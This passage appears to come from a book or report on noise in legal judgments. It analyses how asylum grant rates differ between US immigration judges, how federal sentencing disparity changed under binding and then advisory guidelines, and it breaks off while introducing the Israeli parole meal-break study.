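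Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Chinese applicants had a 7% chance of winning asylum in Atlanta and a 76% chance in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando would attract so many more genuine refugees, but they could not rule out differences between the two groups of applicants.

Grant rates also varied with judges' sex and work history, according to data from 66,443 affirmative asylum cases and the published biographies of 78 female and 169 male judges. Women granted 53.8% of claims and men 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, while those with 11 or more years there granted 31.3%. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) granted 55.4%, against 41.1% for the rest. More women than men came from NGOs, but among judges with no NGO experience, women still granted 49.9% and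 men 36.5%.

Later evidence on these traits is mixed. For 2007 to 2014, GAO found no reliable link between a judge's sex and the result of affirmative cases, the kind that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had studied. In defensive cases, female judges granted asylum at 1.4 times the rate of male judges. GAO left judges' earlier careers out of that analysis, partly because its previous study had found no association between careers and grant rates. The evidence that judges differ greatly is much stronger than the evidence that any of their traits explains why.

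### Adjusting for differences between cases

GAO published its first study of asylum outcomes in 2008, using cases from October 1994 to April 2007. Its 2016 update extended the data to September 2014 and covered 595,795 applications. In both studies, GAO tried to control statistically for differences between applicants.

In the update, GAO estimated an average applicant's chance of winning asylum before different judges. It held constant the applicant's nationality and language, whether the applicant had a lawyer or dependants, whether the application came within a year of arrival and, in defensive cases, whether the government had ever detained the applicant. It also controlled for the judge's sex, experience and caseload, and for the president in office when the judge was appointed. It reported the range of the middle 95% of estimates, which leaves out the most extreme judges.

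From May 2007 to September 2014, the average affirmative applicant would have had a 13% chance of winning before a judge at the strict end of this range and a 60% chance before one at the generous end. The average defensive applicant would have had an 11% chance and a 68% chance. The same applicant could therefore be more than four times as likely to win before one judge as before another in affirmative cases, and about six times as likely in defensive ones. The gaps were also large in the periods covered by the 2008 study, where the smallest, from 1994 to 1997, were 29 percentage points for affirmative cases and 22 for defensive ones.

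GAO's 2008 study, like many others, counted only grants and denials. Its update improved on this by including claims that applicants withdrew or abandoned, which matters because, as Fischman found, applicants give up more often when they are assigned a strict judge. But the update also counted cases that judges closed because the government no longer wanted to pursue them. Its raw grant rates are therefore lower than those in other studies and can't be compared with them directly.

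GAO had no information on the facts of each claim, because EOIR keeps its database to manage workloads. GAO's estimates also cover judges across the country, and some courts may receive stronger claims than others even from applicants of one nationality. *Refugee Roulette* is stronger on this point because it compares judges within a courthouse, but its comparisons of individual judges did not adjust for lawyers or dependants. Together, the studies make it unlikely that differences between applicants explain the gaps. If they did, judges in the same courthouse would have to receive very different claims, year after year, for reasons unrelated to nationality, lawyers or anything else GAO measured.

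### Whether the gaps have narrowed

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research organisation that obtains court records from the government, publishes the asylum denial rate of every immigration judge with at least 100 asylum decisions over six years. According to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), San Francisco had the widest range in the country for fiscal years 2019 to 2024, from 1.3% to 91.6%. The range in New York was nearly as wide, from 3.2% to 92.6%.

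Larger courts tend to have wider ranges, partly because a bigger group is more likely to include someone extreme. San Francisco had 50 judges in the table and New York 79. But size doesn't explain all the differences. El Paso and Tucson each had five judges, with ranges of 66 and 16 points. Miami had 34 judges but a range of only 29 points, because even its most generous judge denied 68.5% of claims.

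The gaps between judges have narrowed before. In 2007, New York judges denied between 9.5% and 91.6% of claims. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* later reported a range of 3.0% to 58.5% there. TRAC says an effort by the courts, which the Attorney General had encouraged, seemed to reduce disparity while it lasted. By 2024, New York's range was wider than in 2007.

The gaps between judges showed no sign of narrowing a year later. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives grant rates of 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and 2.6% to 92.4% in New York, both slightly wider ranges than before. Boston's range grew from 80 to 85 percentage points, while Sacramento's and Arlington's shrank by about 2 points or less. However, each report covers six years of decisions, most of which were also in the previous report, so even a sudden change would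 barely show.

The latest edition has the same weakness. It covers October 2020 to June 2026, mostly before the upheaval of 2025 and 2026. TRAC's *Judge Patrick S. O'Brien* (2026) reports that O'Brien denied 48.8% of 1,166 claims, compared with 28.4% for the San Francisco court as a whole. TRAC also reports that a second San Francisco judge denied 77.9% of 136 claims. The gap between the two judges is still large, though the second judge's shorter record may come mostly from years when denials were more common everywhere.

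Monthly figures point the other way. In June 2026, judges nationwide denied 94.1% of claims, granted asylum in 5.5% and gave some other form of relief in the remaining 0.4%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). When judges grant so few claims, they cannot disagree very often. If a share g of judges would grant a particular claim, the chance that two randomly chosen judges disagree about it is 2g(1 − g). Averaged over all claims, this cannot exceed

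2m(1 − m)

where m is the overall grant rate (assuming that strong claims are no more likely to go to one judge than another). At the end of President Biden's term the grant rate was 32%, so two judges could have disagreed in up to 44% of cases. At 5.5%, the limit is about 10%. Judges across the country therefore almost certainly disagree less often than they did, whatever the six-year tables show.

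### New judges and changed judges

Denials can rise because the government replaces generous judges with strict ones, or because the same judges become stricter. Both have happened.

TRAC counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 38% of the 735 who were working when that period began. Under Biden, an average of 5% left each year. The Trump administration hired none in fiscal year 2025, but in a release covering the following year, EOIR (2026) reported hiring more than 300 permanent judges, a record. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, only 322 had been on the bench before President Trump returned to office.

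Most judges who stayed also became harsher. TRAC found 130 who had decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, and three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points, with a median of 28. Occasion noise would make some judges harsher and others more lenient, so it doesn't explain such a large shift in the same direction by most of them.

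New judges alone cannot account for the fall. The 322 longer-serving judges made up 43% of those deciding cases in 2026. If they also heard 43% of the cases in June, when the overall grant rate was 5.5%, they granted asylum in at most about 13% of their cases (5.5 / 0.43). That maximum assumes that the newer judges granted no asylum at all, and it is far below the national rate of 32% when Biden left office. If the longer-serving judges heard only a quarter of the cases, the maximum would still be only 22%.

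The timing supports this. The grant rate had already dropped from over 50% to 32% during Biden's term, when few judges were leaving. It then halved between August 2024 and August 2025, from 38.2% to 19.2%, before the wave of new judges arrived. Even if the judges who left had granted every claim, about 170 of the 735 would have had to leave to cause that second fall, assuming equal caseloads.

Departures may still have contributed, especially if the government chose whom to dismiss according to how they ruled or where they had worked. One former judge makes a similar claim in a lawsuit. She says she lost her job because she is Black, female and a former advocate for immigrants, and that dozens of similar judges were dismissed or denied permanent posts (Law360, *Ex-Immigration Judge Says Firing Part Of Biased Anti-DEI Push*). No court has yet established whether she is right, but *Refugee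 Roulette* had linked two of those traits, being female and having worked for immigrants' organisations, with higher grant rates.

### Explanations for the rise in denials

If judges now hear weaker claims, they may deny more of them without having become any stricter. GAO found affirmative grant rates above 50% for applicants from China, Cameroon and Ethiopia between 2007 and 2014, and below 5% for those from Mexico, Guatemala and Honduras, so a change in who applies can shift the national rate substantially. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) argues that weaker claims partly explain the rise in denials, because many people with very weak claims crossed the southern border under Biden and their hearings are only now taking place. It also cites the replacement of judges. TRAC's comparison of the 130 long-serving judges does not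 adjust for changes in their caseloads, so weaker claims could account for some of the 33 points.

Approval rates also fell in courts that had been less strict. Leonard (2025) reported in *Asylum approvals plummet at S.F. immigration court during Trump's second term* that the share of applicants who won asylum or other relief in San Francisco dropped from 68% in August 2024 to 41% in August 2025. The national figure fell from 41% to 20%.

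Lawyers make a large difference to an applicant's chances. In *Refugee Roulette*, applicants with lawyers won 45.6% of their cases and those without won 16.3%. Some of this gap must be selection, since lawyers prefer strong cases. But Georgetown University's law clinic won 89% of its cases, and two of the study's authors, who had helped choose those cases, said they selected mainly by hearing date and required only that a claim be genuine. A shortage of lawyers cannot explain the national denial rate of 94% in June 2026. In TRAC's six-year data, judges denied 74% of applicants without lawyers, so the June rate would have been 74% if every applicant had lacked a lawyer and fared no worse than those in the earlier data.

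Detention may have contributed more. Emma Tuohy, an immigration lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that denial rates have always been higher in detained cases, and suggested that the rise was connected to a surge in arrests. TRAC's monthly rates combine detained applicants with everyone else, so they cannot be used to measure how much of the rise is due to detention.

Judges may also become stricter with experience. GAO estimated that an extra seven years on the bench made a judge 28% less likely to grant an affirmative claim, though it found no such pattern in defensive cases. At that rate, a judge who granted half of all claims in 2021 would grant about 40% five years later, a much smaller change than the typical increase in denials.

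Changes in precedent and policy could have affected most judges' decisions at once. When the Attorney General or the Board of Immigration Appeals narrows the definition of persecution, every immigration judge has to follow the new definition, and a judge who then denies more claims is applying the law. Decisions by the Attorney General may have contributed to an earlier rise in denials, as an analyst suggested in the Center for Immigration Studies' *Breaking Down TRAC's Surprising Asylum Stats*.

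Another possibility is that judges fear for their jobs. Satterthwaite and Kim (2026), in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies*, argue that firings, loyalist appointments and pressure are turning the courts into an arm of deportation enforcement. One fired judge, Karen Donoso Stevens, says supervisors ordered her to overrule her own decisions. Yemi (2026), in *Trump DOJ officials bail after fired judge blows the whistle*, relays her allegation from the *Washington Post* and adds that the Justice Department called the *Post*'s story misleading without identifying an error. Such pressure cannot explain the decline under Biden, but it could well have accelerated the fall afterwards. Researchers cannot distinguish it from a change in precedent using denial rates alone, because either would make many judges stricter at the same time. They would need to read the rulings to see whether the reasons had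 changed.

None of these explanations accounts for the differences between judges in the same courthouse. Those judges follow the same precedents and work for the same department, and if cases are assigned roughly at random, they see similar applicants. Policy can change how the whole group rules, but the differences within the group existed under presidents of both parties.

### Uniformity and accuracy

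In its 2026 release, EOIR says that its new judges are committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly". Greater uniformity, which critics of asylum disparities have long wanted, is an improvement only if judges converge on good decisions.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 claims meet the legal test and that judges agree about which claims are strongest. Half the judges grant only the strongest 10 claims, and the other half grant the strongest 50. The strict judges reject 20 valid claims and the generous ones accept 20 invalid claims, so each judge makes 20 mistakes. Two randomly chosen judges disagree on 20 cases on average, because half the time they are the same type and agree on every case, and half the time they disagree on 40. If every judge instead denied every claim, the disagreement, or noise, would fall to zero. But the court would be more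 biased, and each judge would make 30 mistakes, all of which would deny protection to someone who qualifies for it.

Denial rates alone cannot establish whether anything like this happened in 2026, because they do not measure how many claims deserve to succeed. If valid claims have become rare, a court that denies 94% could be more accurate than one that denied half. Written rulings offer some evidence. Bookey and Henderson cite a 2024 review of more than 500 decisions, in which judges most often refused asylum because they read the legal standards narrowly or made other errors, rather than because they disbelieved the applicant. But that sample came from applicants' lawyers, who may be more likely to submit rulings they think are wrong.

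Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not assume that outliers were mistaken, noting that a judge with an unusually high grant rate might be the fair one in a court full of judges who were too strict. They recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, and opposed quotas or discipline based on grant rates alone. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky feared that politicians might respond to such findings by firing the judges whom officials considered outliers, which would severely compromise the independence of the rest.

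The San Francisco immigration court closed in 2026 after a purge of its judges (Rodriguez, 2026, *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges*). From 2019 to 2024, almost 75% of applicants there won some form of relief, compared with 43% nationwide. The court also had the widest gap between judges in the country. That gap will disappear from TRAC's tables as the court's old cases pass out of the six-year window, even though its judges' decisions did not become more alike.

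## Federal sentences before and after guidelines

Since 1987, federal sentencing guidelines have given judges something close to a formula for criminal sentences, which immigration judges lack when they decide asylum claims. For about 17 years, judges generally had to follow the guidelines. Researchers can therefore compare sentencing when judges had wide discretion, when they had little, and after they regained much of it.

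### From Frankel to the Sentencing Reform Act

For most of the twentieth century, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and appeals courts rarely reviewed the choice. Prison was supposed to reform offenders, so judges needed freedom to fit the sentence to the person, and parole boards needed freedom to decide when the person was ready to leave.

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, attacked this system in his book *Criminal Sentences: Law without Order* (1973). He called the powers of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to believe in the rule of law. For example, some judges gave the maximum sentence to men who refused on principle to be drafted, while others gave them almost no time in prison. Frankel added that his argument didn't depend on which judges were right. He wanted an independent commission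 to write rules for sentencing, and he helped to organise the Second Circuit study, whose results seemed to support his criticism.

By then many Americans had lost faith in rehabilitation, and Frankel's complaint appealed to both parties. As Anderson and colleagues recount, liberals objected to unequal treatment, including racial discrimination, while conservatives also thought judges and parole boards were too lenient. Senators Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act, and President Reagan signed it in October 1984.

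The Act abolished parole for future federal offenders and created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. Congress told the Commission to avoid "unwarranted" disparities but never defined the word. In the same years Congress also passed statutes, separate from the guidelines, that set mandatory minimum sentences, mainly for drug and gun crimes. These minimums complicate almost every later attempt to measure the guidelines' effects.

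### How the guidelines produce a range

The guidelines took effect for crimes committed after 1 November 1987. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) explains how judges use them to calculate a sentencing range. The judge gives the crime an offence level from 1 to 43 and puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. A table then gives a range of months for each of the 258 combinations.

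A hypothetical defendant used a gun in a kidnapping, pleaded guilty early, and had already served two sentences, one of two years and one of 90 days.

| Fact | Adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | Starting level of 32 | Level 32 |
| Used a gun | Add 2 levels | Level 34 |
| Accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | Subtract 3 levels | Level 31 |
| Earlier sentence of two years | Add 3 history points | 3 points |
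| Earlier sentence of 90 days | Add 2 history points | 5 points |

Five points put the defendant in category III, where the range at level 31 is 135 to 168 months (11 years and 3 months to 14 years). The top is about 25% above the bottom, the widest range the Act allows for a sentence of this length. With no criminal record, the range would be 108 to 135 months. If the defendant had the same record but lost at trial and did not get the 3-level reduction, the range would be 188 to 235 months.

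When the guidelines were binding, a judge could sentence outside the guideline range on two main grounds. The first was that the defendant had given prosecutors "substantial assistance" against someone else, but the prosecutor had to ask for this reduction. The second was that the case was unusual in a way the Commission had not adequately considered. By the mid-1990s, according to Anderson and colleagues, judges were using the first ground in nearly 20% of cases and the second in another 10 to 12%.

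### What happened to the gap between judges

Anderson and colleagues compared judges' average sentences before and after the guidelines took effect. They kept only the 26 offices that seemed to assign cases at random, which left 77,201 cases from July 1981 to December 1993, about 27% of the federal total.

In their model, the logarithms of the judges' true average sentences follow a bell curve within each office. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, leaves out chance variation. The model also allows for the many cases that end without prison (46% of them in 1986–87) and the few that end in very long terms. The expected gap between two judges, as a share of the average sentence, is then

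2 × [2Φ(σ/√2) − 1]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 1986–87, σ was about 0.15, which gives a gap of 17%. For 1988–93 it was about 0.10, which gives 11%.

The average sentence, counting cases without prison as zero, rose from 29 months in the first period to 35 in the second, while the expected gap fell from 4.9 months to 3.9. That is a drop of about a fifth in months, the measure that may matter more to defendants concerned with time in prison. Relative to the average sentence, the gap shrank by more, about a third, because sentences had become longer.

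The fall was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues also checked whether new judges or new kinds of case could explain it. Among 133 judges who served both in 1986–87 and in 1988–89, the expected gap fell from 18% to 8%. Drug cases had become more common, but giving each type of crime the same weight in both periods made little difference. The result was weaker without 1988, when judges were still adjusting to the guidelines and the Supreme Court had not yet upheld them. With that year left out, the gap between the same judges fell from about 17% to 13%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

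The evidence that the guidelines caused the drop is weaker. Most of the drop had happened by 1988 and 1989, when only about half the cases filed came under the guidelines. The guidelines did not apply to older crimes, and some judges were waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on them. Congress had also passed new mandatory minimums for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. The gap may have started to shrink a little before 1987, though that change was within the margin of error.

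Before the Act, parole authorities used their own grid, based on the crime and the offender's record, to decide when to release prisoners. So two people with very different sentences for the same crime might have gone home at about the same time. The fall from 17% to 11% is in the sentences judges announced, and the fall in time served may have been smaller. Anderson and colleagues reply that the announced sentence matters in itself, because it is how a community publicly condemns a crime.

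The study compares judges' overall averages, so it measures level noise but not pattern noise. The guidelines may well have reduced pattern noise too, since they fix how much each fact counts. Before the guidelines, a judge's average in one two-year period correlated at 0.70 to 0.75 with the same judge's average in the next. This shows that harshness was a lasting trait and that most of the measured gap between judges was not occasion noise.

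In a 1999 study, Paul Hofer, Kevin Blackwell and Barry Ruback also found that judges had less influence on sentences after the guidelines. Yang reports that the share of the variance in sentences due to the judge fell from 2.32% in 1984–85 to 1.24% in 1994–95, which the three described as modest success. Both figures look tiny, partly because variance is in squared units. The square root of 0.0232 is about 0.15, so the standard deviation of the judge effect was about 15% of the standard deviation of all sentences. In the data of Anderson and colleagues, sentences in 1984–85 had a standard deviation of 53 months. If Hofer's courts were similar, a typical judge was about 8 months away from the average, though some of that difference may have been luck.

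A share of variance is also awkward for tracking a trend because it depends on how varied the cases are, as it did in the 1981 survey. Anderson and colleagues make this criticism. They also applied stricter tests of randomness, which only three of the 13 districts in Hofer's study and two other studies of the period passed. Those two smaller studies had mixed results, and one found that disparity had risen in two of its three districts. Still, the largest and most careful study found that disparity fell, and so did Hofer's, which used a different measure and later years.

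### Booker

In *United States v. Booker*, decided on 12 January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. The kidnapping example shows why. Suppose the defendant admitted the kidnapping but not the gun. Without the gun, the offence level is 29 and the range is 108 to 135 months. If the judge then decides that there probably was a gun, the range becomes 135 to 168 months. The judge can impose 168 months because of a fact that the defendant has not admitted and no jury has found beyond reasonable doubt.

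A different majority of the justices made the guidelines advisory instead of requiring juries to find such facts. Judges still have to calculate the range and consider it, but they may then choose another sentence based on the crime, the defendant's history, the purposes of punishment and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities.

Three decisions in 2007 determined how much freedom this gave judges in practice. In *Rita*, the Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. In *Gall*, it told them not to presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, and to defer to the trial judge. *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the guidelines simply because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, in that case the rule that treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder.

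Judges still begin with the guideline range, which may act as an anchor, like the ones in the German experiments, and keep the old disparities from coming straight back. Yang quotes Nancy Gertner, then a federal judge in Boston, who called the guidelines manual a "ready-made anchor".

### Boston and the national data

Researchers had trouble testing this because the Sentencing Commission removes judges' names from the data it publishes. Marquette Law School attributes the removal to an agreement between the Commission and the federal judiciary.

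The legal scholar Ryan Scott used sentencing documents that the Boston court makes public to study 2,262 cases from ten judges who served continuously from 2001 to 2008. According to Yang, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average difference between lenient and harsh judges was more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53%.

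Yang objects that Boston is one courthouse, where disparity rose more than in the average court. Yang also objects that Scott relied on the share of variance that judges explained, which rose from 1.4% to 8.0% in cases without a mandatory minimum, but the 8.0% was not statistically significant. Chance can easily produce a share of that size in a small sample. If ten identical judges sentenced 150 defendants between them, the judge would appear to explain about 6% of the variance (9 / 149). The change in how often individual judges went below the range is more persuasive, because the differences were so large.

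Yang's own study covers the whole country. She linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges by matching the Commission's records to court data compiled by TRAC, using details such as the month, the offence and the exact sentence. She then dropped courthouses where defendants' sex, age, race, education or number of dependants differed between judges by more than chance would explain. That left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses between 2000 and 2009.

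The table gives the standard deviation of the judge effect within a courthouse. The first two columns are in months of prison. The last is in percentage points and covers how often judges sentenced below the guideline range without a prosecutor's request based on substantial assistance.

| Period | All prison sentences | No mandatory minimum charged | Rate of going below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
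| To April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 to *Booker* | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| *Booker* to *Gall* | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| After *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

Yang concludes that disparity has doubled since the guidelines became advisory, from 2.6 months to 5.3, but half of that increase came before *Booker*, between the first period and the second. In April 2003 Congress had passed the PROTECT Act, which made it harder for judges to go below the range, so one would have expected disparity to fall. From the period just before *Booker* to the last one, disparity rose by about a third, and the margins of error overlap. In cases without a mandatory minimum, it hardly rose over that time.

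The last column fits the legal history much better. When the rules were tightest, judges differed least in how often they went below the range, and after *Gall* they differed more than twice as much. They also came to differ more over whether to send a defendant to prison at all, with the standard deviation rising from 2.9 to 5.0 percentage points over the decade. So *Booker* and the decisions that followed it very probably made judges differ more in how they used the guidelines. The effect on the length of prison terms is less certain.

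The guidelines seem to be a weaker anchor for judges who never had to obey them. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* were about 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to sentence below the guideline range without a substantial-assistance request. They were also more likely to sentence above it. After *Gall*, Democratic appointees were about 3 percentage points more likely than Republican appointees to sentence below the range.

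### Thirty cities

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) follows judges in 30 cities from January 2005 to September 2017. The Commission began with 291,763 cases and kept 143,589 from 413 judges. It dropped cases where a mandatory minimum overrode the guideline range, where the defendant received a reduction for substantial assistance, or where the range started below ten months, along with a few smaller groups. It included only judges with at least 50 cases in a period.

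For each case, the Commission calculated the percentage difference between the sentence and the bottom of the guideline range. For example, a 39-month sentence is 38.1% below a range that starts at 63 months. The Commission then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared the judges within each city.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) reports that the average gap between a city's highest and lowest judge grew from 18.2 percentage points before *Gall* to 23.7 in the period up to September 2011, and then to 27.6. The average standard deviation rose from 5.8 to 7.7 and then to 8.3. Over the whole period, the gap grew in 25 of the 30 cities.

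For a typical range that starts at 60 months, a standard deviation of 8.3 points is about 5 months, and the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges is about 16 or 17 months, up from 11.

The Commission did not subtract chance variation, so its figures are somewhat too high. But chance probably does not explain the increase, at least in the bigger courts. Chicago's judges had about 75 cases each in the first period and 123 in the last, so their averages should have differed less by chance in the last period. But their standard deviation rose from 7.9 to 10.6 points.

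Boston was one of the five cities where the extremes moved closer together. This may still be consistent with Scott, because the Commission's first period starts on the day of *Booker* in 2005, and Boston's judges could have moved apart soon after the decision and then closer together again. Some of the judges were also different people in later periods. Since the study starts with *Booker*, it can't be used to measure how much the decision itself changed.

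### Why the estimates differ

Multiplying Yang's standard deviations by 1.13, the right factor for a bell curve, gives an expected gap between two judges of 3.0 months in the first period and 6.0 in the last. The second figure is higher than the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found before there were any guidelines, but this doesn't show that disparity had returned to its old level or worse. Yang counted only people who went to prison, whose sentences are naturally longer, whereas Anderson and colleagues counted everyone whose case reached a judge, including those acquitted.

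The studies also treat different things as given. Yang adjusts for the offence level, and the Commission measures each sentence against the guideline range. Both are reasonable ways to make cases comparable, but the judge settles disputes about the offence level. If one judge believes a kidnapper had a gun and another judge in a similar case does not, the guideline ranges start at 135 and 108 months, and neither method counts that difference as disparity. Anderson and colleagues compared the sentences themselves, so their measure includes it.

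Yang's estimates of the gaps between judges fall by a fifth to a half when she leaves out cases with mandatory-minimum charges, and she infers that prosecutors' uneven use of these charges is a large source of the gaps. That may be right, but sentences in the remaining cases are shorter, so the gap in months would shrink even if judges disagreed by the same percentage. Leaving out these cases can also make the judges' remaining caseloads less comparable, if prosecutors add mandatory-minimum charges more often when they draw a lenient judge.

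These objections cast more doubt on the size of the increase than on its direction. Scott, Yang and the Commission used different courts and measures, and all found that judges' sentences differed more after 2007 than before.

### More recent figures

TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges and 301,326 defendants from January 2016 to December 2020. TRAC calculated each judge's median prison sentence and compared the highest and lowest medians in each of 159 courthouses. The difference was 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, over 60 months in five, and zero in seven. In Philadelphia, which also had the widest gap in the Commission's last period, one judge had a median of zero and another had a median of 64 months.

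These gaps are between the two most extreme judges in a courthouse, so they aren't comparable to the 3.9 months reported by Anderson and colleagues, which is the gap between two typical judges. Some judges in TRAC's data had as few as 50 cases, and with so few, chance can easily move a median by several months. A median of zero means only that at least half of that judge's defendants avoided prison.

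TRAC says the results largely match those of its first national study, almost a decade earlier, with more agreement in some courthouses and less in others. (Marquette Law School notes that TRAC's earliest ranking of districts drew sharp and deserved criticism, and that TRAC then published an improved version in 2012.) TRAC's results and the slower growth the Commission found after 2011 suggest that the gaps widened mostly in the first years of advisory guidelines and have changed less since.

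### The power of prosecutors

Critics of the guidelines have long argued that they moved discretion from judges to prosecutors rather than removing it. Anderson and colleagues, who found the fall in disparity, take this objection seriously. One prosecutor may bring charges that require at least ten years in prison, while another would charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five. Even if every judge followed the rules and inter-judge disparity were zero, the sentence could still double depending on the prosecutor.

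Other people gain influence too. In a drug case, the sentence depends heavily on the amount, and an undercover agent often decides how much to offer to buy. Probation officers advise the judge on the facts and on how the guidelines apply to them. Prosecutors and defence lawyers can also agree on the "facts" as part of a plea bargain. In the kidnapping example, a deal that left out the gun would lower the bottom of the range by 27 months.

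Prosecutors' offices differ. In 1994, judges gave reductions for substantial assistance in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Defendants in Pennsylvania may have had useful information more often, but probably not six times as often. In Connecticut, a committee had to approve every request for a reduction. Yang cites a 2011 report by the Commission, which found that prosecutors in some districts applied extra mandatory penalties to more than 75% of the drug offenders who qualified, while prosecutors in other districts applied them to none.

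Prosecutors chose charges and struck deals before 1987 too, but binding guidelines made those choices matter more, even if prosecutors behaved exactly as before. Before 1987, a judge who thought a charge too harsh could impose a lighter sentence, and the parole board could release the defendant earlier. Under the guidelines the judge often could not do this, and the parole board no longer had a role. The fall in the gap between judges is still a valid finding, because a lottery gives every judge in an office roughly the same mix of prosecutors. But Anderson and colleagues did not measure disparity between prosecutors, so their study cannot show whether a defendant's sentence depended less on luck overall.

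*Booker* gave judges back some power to compensate, but it left mandatory minimums in place. Patrick Fitzgerald, then the chief federal prosecutor in Chicago, told the Commission in 2009 that prosecutors were far less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when they expected the judge to go well below the guidelines. They can even add such a charge after they learn who the judge is. Yang found that the share of cases carrying a mandatory minimum came to vary more between judges in the same courthouse, with the standard deviation rising from 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. This fits Fitzgerald's account but does not prove it, because the figures do not show that the lenient judges received the extra charges.

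Comparisons between judges also cannot detect a bias that prosecutors share. Yang cites research by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, who found that prosecutors were more than twice as likely to bring charges with a mandatory minimum against black defendants as against similar white ones.

### Treating unlike cases alike

A second complaint is that the guidelines and mandatory minimums made sentences uniform by ignoring differences that ought to matter. Senator Kennedy, who had sponsored the 1984 Act, said in 1991 that mandatory minimums gave the same sentence to people with different degrees of guilt and different records. Some economists argued that judges could no longer allow for the reputation and earnings that white-collar offenders lose when convicted. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and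 3% preferred the binding ones.

No measure of disparity can settle this, because the answer depends on which differences between defendants should count. In a 1991 study of its own guidelines, the Commission tried to avoid the problem by grouping cases according to the facts the guidelines treat as relevant. It found that similar cases received more similar sentences under the guidelines than before. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this only confirmed that sentences after 1987 followed the guidelines more closely than earlier sentences did.

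The same issue affects how one should read the increase since *Booker*. According to Law360, the law professor Douglas Berman saw in the 2019 figures "not just growing disparities, but growing disaffinity for overly severe guidelines". Chicago shows how much depends on whether he is right about the severity. Before *Gall*, its judges' sentences were on average 10.1% below the bottom of the range, and by the last period they were 28.1% below. Using the formula bias² + noise², and counting only the differences between judges' averages as noise:

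| If the correct sentence is | Error before *Gall* | Error in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| the bottom of the range | 10.1² + 7.9² = 164 | 28.1² + 10.6² = 902 |
| 28.1% below it | 18.0² + 7.9² = 386 | 0² + 10.6² = 112 |

Chicago's sentences became much worse under the first assumption and much better under the second, even though the judges disagreed more. In both cases, the change in bias matters far more than the change in noise.

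Judges can depart further from the guidelines while their sentences become more alike. In Oklahoma City, the average sentence went from 0.7% below the bottom of the guideline range to 19.3% below, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges fell from 32.1 percentage points to 6.9. The city had only six or seven judges, so one or two of them may account for much of this change.

The Commission has since changed its manual to reflect that the guidelines are advisory. An amendment that took effect in November 2025 removed most of the provisions on departures, but kept the one for substantial assistance. Judges now calculate the range and then go straight to the general factors that *Booker* told them to consider. Another amendment that year made it easier to reduce sentences for people with minor roles in drug trafficking. Removing the departure provisions may have little effect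 on disparity, since judges were already free to leave the range for almost any sensible reason. TRAC's figures stop in 2020, so they can't be used to test this.

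## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over meal breaks

The sentencing studies compare judges with one another, so they provide little evidence on whether the same judge would rule differently at another time of day. The best-known evidence for this comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011) that the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. If hunger or tiredness caused this, it is a very large case of occasion noise. Critics think much of the pattern came from the order in which the boards heard cases, or from how judges chose when to stop.

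### Fifty days of hearings

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings made on 50 days over ten months. The eight judges who made them had an average of 22.5 years' experience. They sat on two boards that together handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. About 78% of the cases were requests for parole. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for something else, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

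A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The first break, for a sandwich and fruit at around ten in the morning, lasted 38 minutes on average, and the lunch break lasted 57 minutes. The judge decided when to take each break, and the morning session ranged from 2 cases to 28.

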